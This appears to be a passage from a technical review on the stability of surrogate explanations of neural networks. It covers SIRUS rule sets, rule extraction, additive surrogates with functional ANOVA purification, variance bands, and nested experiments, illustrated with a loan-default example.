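The I-Net's standard deviation of zero is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a trained I-Net is a fixed function and must produce the same tree all ten times it is given the same weights. A CART program with a fixed seed would also have a standard deviation of zero. The comparable test would be to retrain the I-Net with another seed and new artificial networks, and check whether it still produces the same tree from the same weights. The I-Net's fidelity is more impressive. It was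 the highest on six of the eight data sets, although on the heart-disease data it was only 73.3%, compared with 85.7% for CART with uniform inputs.

I-Nets also have a source of variation that query-based methods don't. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the order of its weights but not its predictions. A surrogate fitted to the network's outputs is unaffected, but an I-Net takes the weights as input and may return a different tree. An analyst can test for this by shuffling the hidden units several times and comparing the trees.

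## Stable rule sets taken from tree ensembles

When two features have nearly equal gains, a small tree may use one and leave out the other, while a rule set can include both. *SIRUS* (Stable and Interpretable Rule Set; Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) grows thousands of small randomised trees, counts how many contain each rule, and keeps the most frequent rules. Its experiments fit rules to observed outcomes rather than to another model's predictions, so most of what follows about neural networks is inference.

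### Why counting is steadier than reading one tree

When a single tree is fitted to 1,000 inputs from the loan network, its first split is on card debt instead of missed payments 38% of the time. The analyst could instead grow a forest on the same inputs, fitting each tree to its own resample and choosing each split from a random two of the three features.

At the root, a third of the trees can split only on missed payments or income, and they split on missed payments. Another third can split only on card debt or income, and they split on card debt. The remaining third can split on missed payments or card debt, which are nearly tied. Missed payments and card debt are therefore each at the root of 33% to 67% of the trees, regardless of which has the higher gain in a particular pseudo-sample. An analyst who keeps every rule that appears in more than 25% of trees therefore keeps both one-condition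 rules in every refit.

Rules with two conditions are less stable. "Missed payment and low income" appears in about two-thirds of the trees that start with missed payments, or 22% to 44% of the forest. In about 27% of pseudo-samples of this size, the rules that combine income with one of the two features fall below the 25% threshold. With 100,000 inputs, missed payments are chosen over card debt in nearly every resample, and about 98% of refits give the same list. Near ties therefore still occur with counting, but in the frequencies rather than the gains, and they affect only the rules close to the threshold.

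### How SIRUS builds its list

SIRUS requires every split on a numerical feature to use one of that feature's deciles, the nine values that divide the data into ten equal groups. Without this restriction, trees grown on different samples would almost never share a threshold, so SIRUS could not usefully count how often each rule recurs across trees. The restriction also rules out splits within the lowest or highest tenth of a feature's values, where greedy trees tend to split when there is no real signal.

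It then grows the trees, normally to two levels. With 100 features, there are about 1,000 possible rules with one condition, a million with two and ten billion with three, so a three-condition rule seldom recurs often enough to be kept. Bénard and colleagues found that a third level significantly improved accuracy on only one of 19 data sets. Stopping at two levels could reduce accuracy more when the network relies on three-way interactions.

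By default, each split considers a random third of the features. With only three features, each split considers just one, so each feature would be at the root of a third of the trees whatever the network computed. An irrelevant feature would look as important as any other, and the list would be stable because of the random sampling, not because of the network. An analyst with few features should raise the number considered at each split.

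SIRUS records the path to every node, including internal nodes. It treats each path as an unordered set of conditions, so "high debt and low income" is the same rule whether a tree splits on debt or income first. A rule's frequency is the share of trees that contain it, and SIRUS keeps the rules whose frequency exceeds a threshold, p₀.

Many of the surviving rules are redundant. Each rule gives one probability to applicants who meet its conditions and another to all others, so "missed payment" and "no missed payment" are the same rule. If the list already contains "missed payment" and "missed payment and low income", the rule "missed payment and higher income" adds nothing, because it covers the applicants who meet the first rule but not the second. SIRUS goes through the rules in order of frequency and drops any that a linear combination of earlier ones can reproduce. This step is deterministic,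 so Bénard and colleagues argue that it adds no instability. However, its result depends on the ranking, so two refits can keep different rules if two interchangeable ones have nearly equal frequencies.

Finally, SIRUS averages the probabilities from the remaining rules. When the researchers limited it to one-condition rules on *Titanic* data, it produced this list:

```
IF male                  THEN survival 19%  ELSE 74%
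IF first or second class THEN survival 56%  ELSE 24%
```

A woman in third class gets the average of 74% and 24%, or 49%. Every rule contributes to every prediction, unlike in a rule list.

### How many trees the count needs

Suppose p₀ is 0.25 and a rule has a true frequency of 0.30, meaning it would appear in 30% of trees if infinitely many were grown on the same data. In a forest of M trees, its observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / M), which is 0.046 for 100 trees and 0.014 for 1,000. The table compares this rule with one whose true frequency is 0.251.

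| Trees | Chance of dropping the rule at 0.30 | Chance of dropping the rule at 0.251 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 49% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 41% |
| 100,000 | Almost zero | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost zero | 1% |

The number of trees needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, just as the number of inputs does for a near tie between splits. Reducing the risk to 5% takes about 230 trees for the first rule and 510,000 for the second. It is easier to move p₀ into a wide gap between the observed frequencies and keep it there for all refits.

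SIRUS stops adding trees when it estimates that a second run on the same data would share 95% of the rules on average. On nine data sets, this took between 4,220 and 20,650 trees, and repeated runs shared 94% to 96% of their rules. Bénard and colleagues estimate that this is about ten times as many trees as accuracy alone requires.

More trees remove only the variation that comes from the random seed. A new sample also changes the true frequencies. The researchers split the variance of an observed frequency into two parts:

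variance = p(1 − p)/M + (1 − 1/M)V,

where p is the rule's average frequency over possible data sets and V is the variance of its true frequency between them. If that frequency has a standard deviation of 0.02, a rule that averages 0.30 falls below 0.25 in about 0.6% of refits, however many trees each forest has. A rule that averages 0.251 does so in 48%.

With a network, the analyst can avoid the second term by fixing the cut points and giving every tree its own pseudo-sample. The trees are then independent, and the variance is p(1 − p)/M. For 10,000 trees with 1,000 inputs each, this takes ten million queries. Bénard and colleagues could not do this because they worked with fixed data sets.

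### The stability theorem

Bénard and colleagues prove that, for a large enough sample, SIRUS gives the same list on independent samples with a probability that approaches 1. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each tree uses a subsample whose size grows without limit but becomes a vanishing share of the full sample.
- The number of trees grows without limit.
- The features have a joint density that is positive everywhere, and each feature's own density is continuous, bounded and positive.

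Under these assumptions, every rule's observed frequency converges to a fixed value that depends only on the population. The set of selected rules then converges too, and the Dice-Sørensen overlap between two lists approaches 1, unless p₀ equals one of those values. In that case, a rule with that limiting frequency can keep entering and leaving the list.

The theorem doesn't assume noisy labels, so it should cover hard labels from a fixed network if the inputs are drawn independently from a suitable distribution, such as the mixture of bell curves that Bastani and colleagues sample from. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the loan network, because yes-or-no features have no density, although such features also have no thresholds to vary.

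An analyst can also approach the theorem's conditions more easily with a network than with a fixed data set, because they can keep generating inputs. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the analyst can't use it to work out how many inputs are enough. It also doesn't guarantee that the final list predicts well.

### Stability and accuracy on observed outcomes

Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with several other methods on 19 public classification data sets. RuleFit takes rules from a boosted ensemble, in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, and selects and weights them by penalised regression. Node Harvest takes rules from a random forest and weights them by quadratic optimisation. RIPPER builds rules greedily, and CBA and Bayesian Rule Lists start from combinations of conditions that occur often in the data.

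The researchers measured stability as the average overlap between rules from different folds of a ten-fold cross-validation. Error is the chance that a model ranks a random negative case above a random positive one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaging their published results over the data sets gives these figures:

| Method | Rules | Stability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
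| Bayesian Rule Lists (18 data sets) | 6 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| CBA | 30 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| CART | 9 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Node Harvest | 30 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| RIPPER | 5 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Random forest | – | – | 0.09 |

SIRUS had the best average stability and was nearly as accurate as the most accurate rule methods, though Bayesian Rule Lists were more stable on seven of the 18 data sets on which both were run. SIRUS's stability advantage over RuleFit and Node Harvest can't come from its use of deciles alone, because the researchers discretised the data the same way for every method when measuring stability.

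These figures probably overstate the similarity between lists from separate samples, because any two training sets in a ten-fold cross-validation share 89% of their cases. However, an analyst can make the pseudo-samples far larger than these data sets, most of which had fewer than 1,500 cases.

One case study comes closer to a refit with a new seed. It used 590 measurements on each of 1,567 semiconductor units to predict which units would fail a test. SIRUS returned the same six rules when run twice on the same data, while RuleFit and Node Harvest each returned quite different lists in their two runs. SIRUS had an error of 0.30, against 0.29 for a random forest and 0.48 for CART.

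For numerical outcomes, *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) replaces the plain average with weights from a ridge regression. This version is relevant to surrogates because soft labels are numerical. It was again more stable than RuleFit and Node Harvest, but later evidence suggests a larger loss of accuracy.

In *MOSS*, Liu and Mazumder (2025) compared rule methods on 30 regression data sets, using 15 rules for each method. SIRUS ranked first for stability and nearly last for accuracy. On a galaxy data set, nine SIRUS rules explained 74% of the variance in new cases, and two of the rules appeared in all five training splits. Nine RuleFit rules explained 85%, but none appeared in all five splits.

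Liu and Mazumder attribute the loss to SIRUS selecting rules by how often they appear, without considering how much they improve the fit. Their method, MOSS, searches for the set of rules with the lowest error whose frequencies add up to at least a chosen minimum. On the galaxy data, MOSS explained 83% of the variance, with four rules common to all five splits. On 24 of the data sets, the MOSS setting that most favoured stability was within one standard error of SIRUS for stability and explained about 10% more variance on average. MOSS seems a better starting point for a soft-label surrogate, though they also used observed outcomes.

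### What the coarse thresholds cost

Bénard and colleagues isolated the effect of the deciles by comparing ordinary random forests with forests that could split only at deciles. On most data sets the error hardly changed. It rose from 0.17 to 0.18 for diabetes and from 0.23 to 0.25 for liver disorders. On data about diseased trees, however, it rose from 0.007 to 0.02, and with only one cut point per feature it reached 0.15. The regression version had a worse result on a computer hardware data set, where using deciles raised a forest's unexplained variance from 0.13 to 0.24.

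Limiting cut points to deciles can reduce a surrogate's accuracy most when the network reacts to rare values. Suppose a network flags the 3% of applicants with the highest debt. The nearest decile separates the top 10%, so a rule that uses it also covers another 7% of applicants, whom the network doesn't flag. The analyst can add cut points near the top of the range, or use values that already mean something to the reader, such as a legal income limit.

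Finer cut points also have a drawback, because they can divide the count between neighbouring thresholds. If 40% of trees would split at one income threshold on a coarse grid, and a finer grid offers two equally good ones, each may appear in only 20% of trees. With p₀ at 0.25, SIRUS would drop both, even though 40% of the trees split on income at about that level. Adding up the frequencies of neighbouring thresholds before selecting rules would reveal this.

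### Fitting the rules to a network

To turn SIRUS into a surrogate, the analyst replaces the observed outcomes with the network's outputs. The analyst again has to choose the input distribution first. The cut points depend only on the inputs, so the analyst can compute them once from a very large sample, without querying the network, and reuse them in every refit.

Hard labels suit the classification version, and soft labels need the regression version or MOSS. The analyst grows the forest, extracts the rules and sets p₀ using fidelity measured on separate inputs. Bénard and colleagues choose p₀ by repeated cross-validation, taking the shortest list whose error is within two standard deviations of the lowest. The same rule works with fidelity in place of accuracy. But if the analyst repeats this choice for every refit, p₀ may change, and the lists will vary more.

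The forest imitates the network and the rules summarise the forest, so fidelity must be measured between the final rules and the network. Comparing the forest with the network as well shows whether any loss occurs in fitting the forest or in extracting the rules. If the forest matches the network poorly, extracting more rules from it won't help much.

Plain averaging also pulls probabilities towards the middle. For the loan network, a list with only "missed payment" and "cards near limit" gives probabilities between 0.25 and 0.74, while the network's range from 0.04 to 0.95. The list still matches the network's class for 90% of applicants. The error measure in the classification experiments depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it would not detect this narrower range. A surrogate's report should include the average difference between its probabilities and the network's.

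Finally, the analyst reruns the whole procedure on the same network with new inputs and a new seed, then reports how much the resulting lists of rules overlap and how often their predictions agree. SIRUS's overlap measure compares only the rules' conditions. Two lists can share the condition "missed payment" but attach different probabilities to it, so the probabilities need a separate comparison.

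### Evidence from rules extracted from networks

No published study appears to have fitted SIRUS repeatedly to one fixed neural network. Research on extracting rules from networks is much older, but it has mostly treated stability differently.

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) presents a method for reading rules from a network's weights instead of sampling its outputs. The method groups connections with similar weights, gives each group its average weight and removes groups that have no effect. Each resulting rule applies when at least M of N conditions hold. The loan network's hard labels fit this format exactly: "default if at least two of missed payments, card debt and low income apply." Ordinary rules need three statements to express this and can do so in several ways. A richer rule format can therefore remove some structural variation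 without changing the sampling.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed consistency as one of four criteria for extracted rules, together with fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) defines rules as consistent if those extracted under different training sessions classify test cases in the same way. This is functional stability, so two rule sets can be perfectly consistent without sharing a single rule. It also differs from surrogate-fitting variance, because a new training session can change the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the word in a logical sense, calling rules consistent if some network could obey them all at once.

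Zhou also argues that accuracy is irrelevant when the purpose is to understand a network. Rules that are more accurate than the network must differ from it somewhere, so they can't show how it works. This argument applies to *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolved rule sets to imitate networks on three clinical benchmarks. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the networks on familiar data and more accurate on data unlike the training set. Higher accuracy on unfamiliar data is good if the rules will replace the network, but it also means the rules and the network disagree there.

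*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracted rules with 94% accuracy from a network with 96.3% accuracy, and reports results that varied less across five folds than those of ECLAIRE, a rival method. It also compares how often each feature appears in the rules from each fold. The training data differ between folds, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of refitting rules to one network.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) measured the overlap between rules from reinforcement-learning agents trained with eight different seeds. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but 0.10 on Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Between two seeds on Acrobot, 77 of the 98 shared conditions led to different actions, while none of the 77 shared conditions on CartPole did. This variation comes from training, but the conflicts show why an analyst should compare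 what rules predict as well as when they apply.

A direct test of SIRUS would freeze one network, fit perhaps 100 rule lists, each with fresh inputs, and compare their overlap and fidelity with those of single trees given the same total number of queries. The number of queries needs to match because a single greedy tree also becomes stable in the loan example when it has 100,000 inputs. The comparison would be most informative for a network with many correlated numerical features, where a single tree has the most near ties to resolve and a forest is most likely to split its count among similar rules.

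## How much the curves of an additive surrogate vary

In symbols, an additive surrogate is

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p),

where β₀ is the intercept and each f is a shape function. Some versions add pairwise terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), for effects that depend on two features together.

When two features have nearly equal gains, an additive model can include both, as a rule set can. If the analyst fits the curves by least squares, a small change in the inputs usually changes each curve only slightly.

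For the loan network, the best additive surrogate starts from an average probability of 0.495. It adds 0.155 for missed payments, 0.150 for card debt and 0.166 for low income, and subtracts the same amount when the risk factor is absent. A missed payment therefore raises the predicted probability by 0.31, and card debt by 0.30. The surrogate predicts the same class as the network for every applicant, while the best two-level trees do so for 90% of applicants. Its probabilities typically differ from the network's by about 0.03, because income affects the network's output more when an applicant has only one of the other two risk factors.

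With 1,000 inputs and soft labels, the estimated effects of missed payments and card debt are each within 0.009 of their true values in 95% of refits. With drawn labels, the margin is about 0.07.

Near ties still matter if a reader ranks the features by effect size. Card debt ranks above missed payments in about 13% of refits. A refit that overstates one of these two effects usually understates the other by almost as much, so their sum stays within 0.002 of 0.61, while their difference varies by up to 0.018 around its true value of 0.01.

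### When two features carry the same information

This trade-off grows as the features become more alike. Suppose two credit agencies each supply a debt score, x₁ and x₂. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.988. The network's output depends on x₁ + x₂. Here are three additive models that almost match it:

| Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Variance of x₁ + x₂ explained |
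|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ | 100% |
| 2x₁ | 0 | 99.4% |
| 3x₁ | −x₂ | 97.6% |

One model gives no weight to the second agency's score, and another counts a higher score from that agency in the applicant's favor. For most applicants, all three models give nearly the same total.

The spread of least-squares refits across such models depends on the part of the network's output that no additive model can reproduce. If that part has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to the scores, refits with 1,000 inputs give each slope as 1 ± 0.20, but the sum of the slopes as 2 ± 0.03. With uncorrelated scores, each slope would be 1 ± 0.03. Matching that precision with the correlated scores takes 42 times as many inputs, because the variance of a slope is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the scores.

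More inputs therefore solve the problem unless the features are identical. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) discusses that case. With two identical features, any division of the effect between them gives the same predictions, so no amount of data can determine the division. The analyst has to drop one feature, combine the two, or add a rule for dividing the effect. A ridge penalty divides it equally in every refit. A penalty on correlation between the fitted curves leads the model to use only one of the features, chosen arbitrarily, so refits switch between features as they do with trees.

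Curves are also uncertain where inputs are scarce. If a shape function consists of steps, the height of each step is roughly an average over the inputs in that step, so a step that covers 1% of the inputs is about three times as noisy as one that covers 10%. An analyst who can query the network can generate extra inputs in the sparse region and give them less weight to keep the overall input distribution the same.

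### Centring and the functional ANOVA

Some differences between refits come only from how the same function is written down. For example, adding 0.1 to one curve and subtracting 0.1 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. The usual solution is to centre each curve so that it averages zero over the inputs, and let the intercept hold the overall mean.

The analyst should centre all refits on the same reference inputs. If each refit of the loan surrogate uses its own 1,000 inputs, the share of applicants with a missed payment varies between refits. This moves the centred curve up or down by about 0.005, which is as large as the standard deviation of the effect itself.

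Pairwise terms allow larger rearrangements. The earlier rule predicts default for applicants with both high debt and low income, where each condition holds for half the applicants, independently. One additive model could have two flat curves and represent the whole rule in the pair term. Another could give each feature a main effect of 0.5 and use the pair term only for the remainder. The two models make identical predictions, but the flat debt curve in the first seems to show that debt has no effect of its own.

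Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, resolve this by counting as interaction only what the individual curves can't explain. They use conditions that Hooker set out in 2007 for features that may be correlated. For two features with joint distribution w, the conditions are:

- the average of f₁ over x₁ is zero, and the average of f₂ over x₂ is zero;
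- for every value of x₁, Σ w(x₁, x₂) f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0, where the sum runs over x₂;
- for every value of x₂, the same sum over x₁ is also zero.

Together these make the pair term uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone. A function then has only one decomposition, as long as no feature is fully determined by the others. The default rule has an intercept of 0.25. Each condition adds 0.25 if it holds and subtracts 0.25 if it doesn't. The pair term adds 0.25 if both conditions hold or neither does, and subtracts 0.25 otherwise.

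To find this form, Lengerich and colleagues store the pair term as a table. They subtract each row's weighted average from the row and add it to the row feature's curve, do the same for the columns, and repeat until every average is zero. Finally, they centre the curves, and none of these steps changes the model's predictions.

They also offer a proof that the remaining adjustment at least halves at every step, but this can't be right for strongly correlated features. With two yes-or-no features whose correlation is r, a full pass over rows and columns multiplies the remaining adjustment by r². For missed payments and card debt, r is 0.6, so seven passes reduce it about a thousandfold. At a correlation of 0.988, the same reduction takes nearly 290 passes. An analyst who stops too early could mistake the remaining error for a difference between refits.

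The decomposition also depends on the input distribution. In the default rule, the main effect of debt equals the share of applicants with low income. It is 0.5 if half of them have low incomes and 0.1 if a tenth do, even though the rule is the same. When Lengerich and colleagues fitted additive models to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, the size of the main effects changed considerably with the distribution they used. Refits are therefore comparable only if they use the same input distribution.

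Once two refits have the same centring and the same distribution, any remaining difference between their curves means that they are different functions.

| Difference between refits | What removes it |
|---|---|
| A constant moved from one curve to another | Centring on one reference set |
| A main effect moved into a pair term | The functional ANOVA conditions |
| An effect traded between nearly identical features | More inputs |
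| An effect traded between exactly identical features | Combining the features, or a rule for dividing the effect |
| A noisy curve where inputs are scarce | More inputs in that region |

### Additive surrogates of neural networks

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) ran the main experiments with neural-network teachers in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. Their main teacher had two hidden layers of 512 units each. They fitted two kinds of additive surrogate to its outputs by least squares. One used splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomials, and the other used averaged ensembles of small trees, each restricted to one feature.

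An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), reports fidelity on five data sets as the root-mean-square difference from the network's scores. The table compares the surrogates with partial dependence, which sets one feature to a chosen value in every row and averages the network's outputs. Lower values mean higher fidelity, and the scales differ between data sets.

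| Data set | Splines | Trees | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Loan risk | 1.71 | 1.74 | 3.85 |
| Magic | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| FICO credit | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The surrogates' fidelity varied by no more than about 0.01 across five splits of the data. The researchers didn't compare the curves numerically between splits, and stable fidelity is little evidence that the curves were stable too. In the example with two debt scores, a refit with slopes of 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 and 1 would raise the error only from 0.500 to 0.501.

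The agreement between spline and tree surrogates is better evidence. The two produced similar curves from the same network, although the tree-based curves were slightly more jagged where data were scarce. This suggests that the shapes don't depend heavily on the fitting method, but the curves were compared by eye.

Similar curves can still describe the network badly. On the bike data, the surrogates differed from the network by 0.92, while the network's error in predicting rentals was 0.38. Demand peaks during the morning and evening commutes on working days but around midday on other days. A single curve for the time of day averages these patterns, so its shape depends on how many working days are in the data. Adding pairwise terms cut the surrogate's error in predicting rentals from 0.98 to 0.60.

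A simulation shows how interactions can affect single-feature curves. One term in the true function was |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|. Its average over x₃ is 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which peaks at x₄ = 0, and that peak appeared in the surrogate's curve for x₄. Another term, x₁x₂, averages to zero over either feature and did not appear in the curves.

Tan and colleagues also tested correlated features. In the bike data, they doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, retrained the network and fitted a new surrogate. The curve for temperature rose in that range, but so did the curve for "feeling temperature", which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. When they instead changed the labels for a range of humidity, which has much weaker correlations with other features, the surrogate recovered the change in the humidity curve. Because they retrained the network,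 we can't tell from the temperature test whether the network used both features or the surrogate divided the effect between them. Querying the network while changing one of the two temperature features and holding the other fixed would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Differences between algorithms and between seeds

Some curves differ because they were fitted with different algorithms, and more data may not remove the differences. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared additive models trained on ten classification data sets with no teacher. The most accurate algorithms had similar accuracy but produced different curves.

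One comparison used two versions of the explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from many small trees. The standard version updates the features in turn, so it spreads an effect across correlated features. The greedy version always improves the curve of the most useful feature next, so it assigns most of the effect to the strongest features. On reoffending data, the standard version showed a clear effect of race and the greedy version showed little or none, although their overall losses were close, at 0.586 and 0.589. For the 31 Asian defendants, the greedy version's loss was about 6% higher than the standard version's.

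An auditor who refits only the greedy version might see a flat curve for race every time and wrongly conclude that race is unrelated to the predictions. The effect may be in the curves of correlated features. To find possible bias, Chang and colleagues recommend models that use more of the features. Fitting both versions to the same network would show whether the conclusion depends on which version is used.

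The shape of a curve also depends on the method used to fit it. In hospital data, the risk of death dropped sharply at 332, the average value of an oxygen measurement. Staff often didn't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average. The boosting machine captured the drop. A spline is too smooth to follow a sudden change at one value, so it underestimated the risk for patients with values between 300 and 600. Refits would repeat this error.

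Neural additive models use a small neural network for each curve and train these networks together. Zhang and colleagues trained such models on simulated data with no teacher, using five random seeds for each set of features. The outcome depended on features 1, 5 and 6, but feature 5 was nearly the square of feature 3.

| Features used | Test error (mean ± standard deviation over seeds) |
|---|---|
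| All seven | 0.521 ± 0.010 |
| 1, 5 and 6 | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

Replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised the error by about as much as the spread between seeds, so the error alone gives an analyst little reason to prefer one explanation over the other. However, the standard deviations measure variation in the error, not how much a feature's curve changes with the seed.

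Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, found closer agreement when he compared several ways of training additive models, mostly on California house prices. The methods that converged produced matching shape functions. These models also learned from data. However, Chang and colleagues' results show that such agreement isn't guaranteed on other data.

Di Cecco's measure of interaction is useful for surrogates because it needs only a model's outputs. It takes two inputs, swaps the value of one feature between them, and adds the outputs for the two original inputs and subtracts the outputs for the two swapped ones. The result is always zero if the model is additive. Take one loan applicant with both missed payments and card debt and a low income, and another with only missed payments and a higher income. Swapping their incomes gives

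0.95 + 0.27 − 0.65 − 0.73 = −0.16,

so the network isn't additive in income. Averaging the square of this quantity over many pairs shows how much of the network an additive surrogate will miss.

Di Cecco also used this average as a penalty while training networks. A mild penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the squared error only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.378. An additive surrogate should match such a network better, but training with the penalty produces a new network, so it can't help explain one already in use.

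### Bands from repeated fits

To show how much a curve varies, an analyst can refit the surrogate to the same network with fresh inputs, centre all the curves on the same reference set, and calculate their standard deviation at each value of the feature. If the curves are roughly normal around their mean, a pointwise band of 1.96 standard deviations on each side contains 95% of refits at any one value.

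A refitted curve can lie inside a pointwise band at most feature values and outside it at others. If a curve had 20 independent steps, only 36% of refits would stay inside a 95% pointwise band at all of them (0.95²⁰). A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain 95% of whole curves. To build one, the analyst finds each refit's largest distance from the mean curve, measured in standard deviations at that point, and takes the value that 95% of refits don't exceed. The band extends that many standard deviations above and below the mean curve. With 20 independent steps, the number would be about 3.0 instead of 1.96. It is usually smaller for real curves, because neighbouring values tend to move together.

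A pointwise band is enough for a question about one value chosen in advance, such as the effect of being 50 years old. A claim about the whole curve, such as that risk never falls with age, needs a simultaneous band. If the claim covers several features, the band should cover all their curves together.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) shows pointwise bands for additive surrogates of risk scores, including COMPAS. The researchers had the scores but couldn't query the models behind them, so they resampled one data set in two stages. They made K outer splits, averaged L surrogates fitted within each, and set the band's width from the variance of the K averages. Each average still contains some noise from its L fits, so the method overestimates the variance.

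Tan and colleagues also fitted additive models to whether defendants actually reoffended. Above age 70, the band for these models was much wider than for the COMPAS surrogates. Only 0.5% of the defendants, fewer than 35 people, were that old. The COMPAS scores may have varied less than the outcomes at those ages, and Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may use a deliberately simple rule there. A narrow band around a surrogate therefore doesn't show that the teacher's predictions for older defendants are reliable.

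In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) calculate confidence intervals without repeated fitting. They replace the usual sum of trees with a moving average, which makes each curve approximately normal in large samples, with a standard error of order n^(−1/3). The time to calculate an interval depends on the number of steps in the curves, not on the number of observations.

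Their theory is for models trained on noisy data, and two of its assumptions fit surrogates poorly. The first is that errors are random, independent of the features and constant in variance. With soft labels from a network, the error is any interaction the curves leave out, which depends on the features. In the loan network, the error is four times as large for applicants who have missed payments or card debt, but not both, as for the rest. The second assumption is that every combination of feature values is reasonably common, which rules out nearly identical features. Refitting with fresh inputs takes more computation but needs neither assumption.

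When features are correlated, separate bands can make the surrogate look less stable than it is. In the example with two debt scores, each slope varies by 0.20, but their combined contribution varies much less for an applicant with similar scores from both agencies. The analyst can add the two curves for each real applicant and also give a band for the sum. If this joint band is narrow and the separate bands are wide, a reader can learn from the surrogate how debt affects the network's output, but not which agency's score matters more.

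### Averaging the curves

The average of several additive models is another additive model, because each averaged curve still depends on only one feature:

average prediction = average β₀ + average f₁(x₁) + … + average f_p(x_p).

An analyst can fit 100 additive surrogates and publish one averaged curve per feature. An average of small trees, by contrast, is no longer a readable tree. One-split trees are an exception because each uses only one feature, which makes their average additive.

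If each of the 100 loan surrogates is fitted to 1,000 fresh inputs, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the missed-payment effect from 0.0046 to about 0.0005. Card debt then almost never ranks above missed payments. A single fit of simple least-squares curves to all 100,000 inputs would be about as stable. Averaging helps more when the fitting program also makes random or greedy choices.

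Pair terms don't complicate this, because Lengerich and colleagues show that applying the functional ANOVA conditions before or after averaging gives the same result, provided the distribution is the same. If the surrogate predicts log-odds, though, the analyst should average the log-odds rather than the probabilities. The conversion from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear, so the average of the probabilities is generally not additive on either scale.

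The averaged model has the same form as a single refit, so it should be just as easy to read. In a user study by Tan and colleagues, 24 people saw either an additive surrogate with five curves or a four-level tree fitted to the same neural network. Of those who saw the curves, 45% ranked all five features correctly by importance, while nobody who saw the tree did. The groups were small, and ranking features is the task where unstable curves would mislead readers most.

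Averaging the curves can hide disagreement between refits, however. If a greedy program assigns the whole effect to one debt score in half the refits and to the other score in the rest, the average curve for each score has a moderate slope that appears in no single refit. Plotting the individual curves faintly behind the average would show that they fall into two groups.

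## Separating the surrogate's variation from the network's

A band from repeated fits to one network shows how far an additive surrogate's curves would move with new inputs, but not how far they would move if the bank retrained the network, which banks do regularly. To measure both kinds of variation, an analyst has to train several networks and fit several surrogates to each.

### The nested experiment

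Let Y be any number that describes a surrogate, such as the probability of default it gives to one particular applicant. The analyst trains K networks and fits R surrogates to each, using fresh inputs every time. By the law of total variance,

total variance = average variance among refits to one network + variance between the networks' true means,

where a network's true mean is the average of Y over unlimited refits. The average variance among refits is the surrogate-fitting variance, and the variance between true means is the network variance.

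The analyst has only R refits per network, so each observed mean still contains some fitting noise. The means would differ a little even if all the networks were identical. This noise has a variance of the within-network variance divided by R, which the analyst subtracts:

network variance = variance of the per-network means − (within-network variance / R).

Suppose the within-network variance is 0.040, the variance of the network means is 0.014, and each network has 10 refits. Fitting contributes 0.040/10 = 0.004 to the variance of the means, so the network variance is 0.014 − 0.004 = 0.010. The total variance for one surrogate of one network is therefore 0.050, and 80% of it comes from fitting. With only one refit per network, the analyst could estimate the total but not how much of it came from fitting.

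The number of networks limits the precision of this estimate. With ten networks and roughly normal means, a 95% interval for the network variance runs from about 0.003 to 0.043, so the share due to fitting could be between 48% and 94%. Fitting five surrogates to each of 20 networks would keep the total at 100 and reduce the standard error slightly, from 0.0066 to 0.0060, but would require twice as much network training. When the true network variance is small, the estimate can be negative, and the analyst should then report it as indistinguishable from zero.

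### Comparing structures

Tree structures have no mean or variance, but the analyst can compare two agreement rates. One is the chance that two surrogates of the same network match, and the other is the chance that surrogates of two different networks match. The share of variation due to fitting is then

(1 − agreement within a network) / (1 − agreement across networks).

This is the law of total variance applied to Gini impurity, with tree structures in place of classes.

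In the loan network, missed payments have a gain 0.002 higher than card debt. The table shows how often two surrogates have the same feature at the root, assuming that retraining reverses this gap half the time.

| Inputs per fit | Agreement within a network | Agreement across networks | Share due to fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53% | 50% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | 50% | Under 1% |

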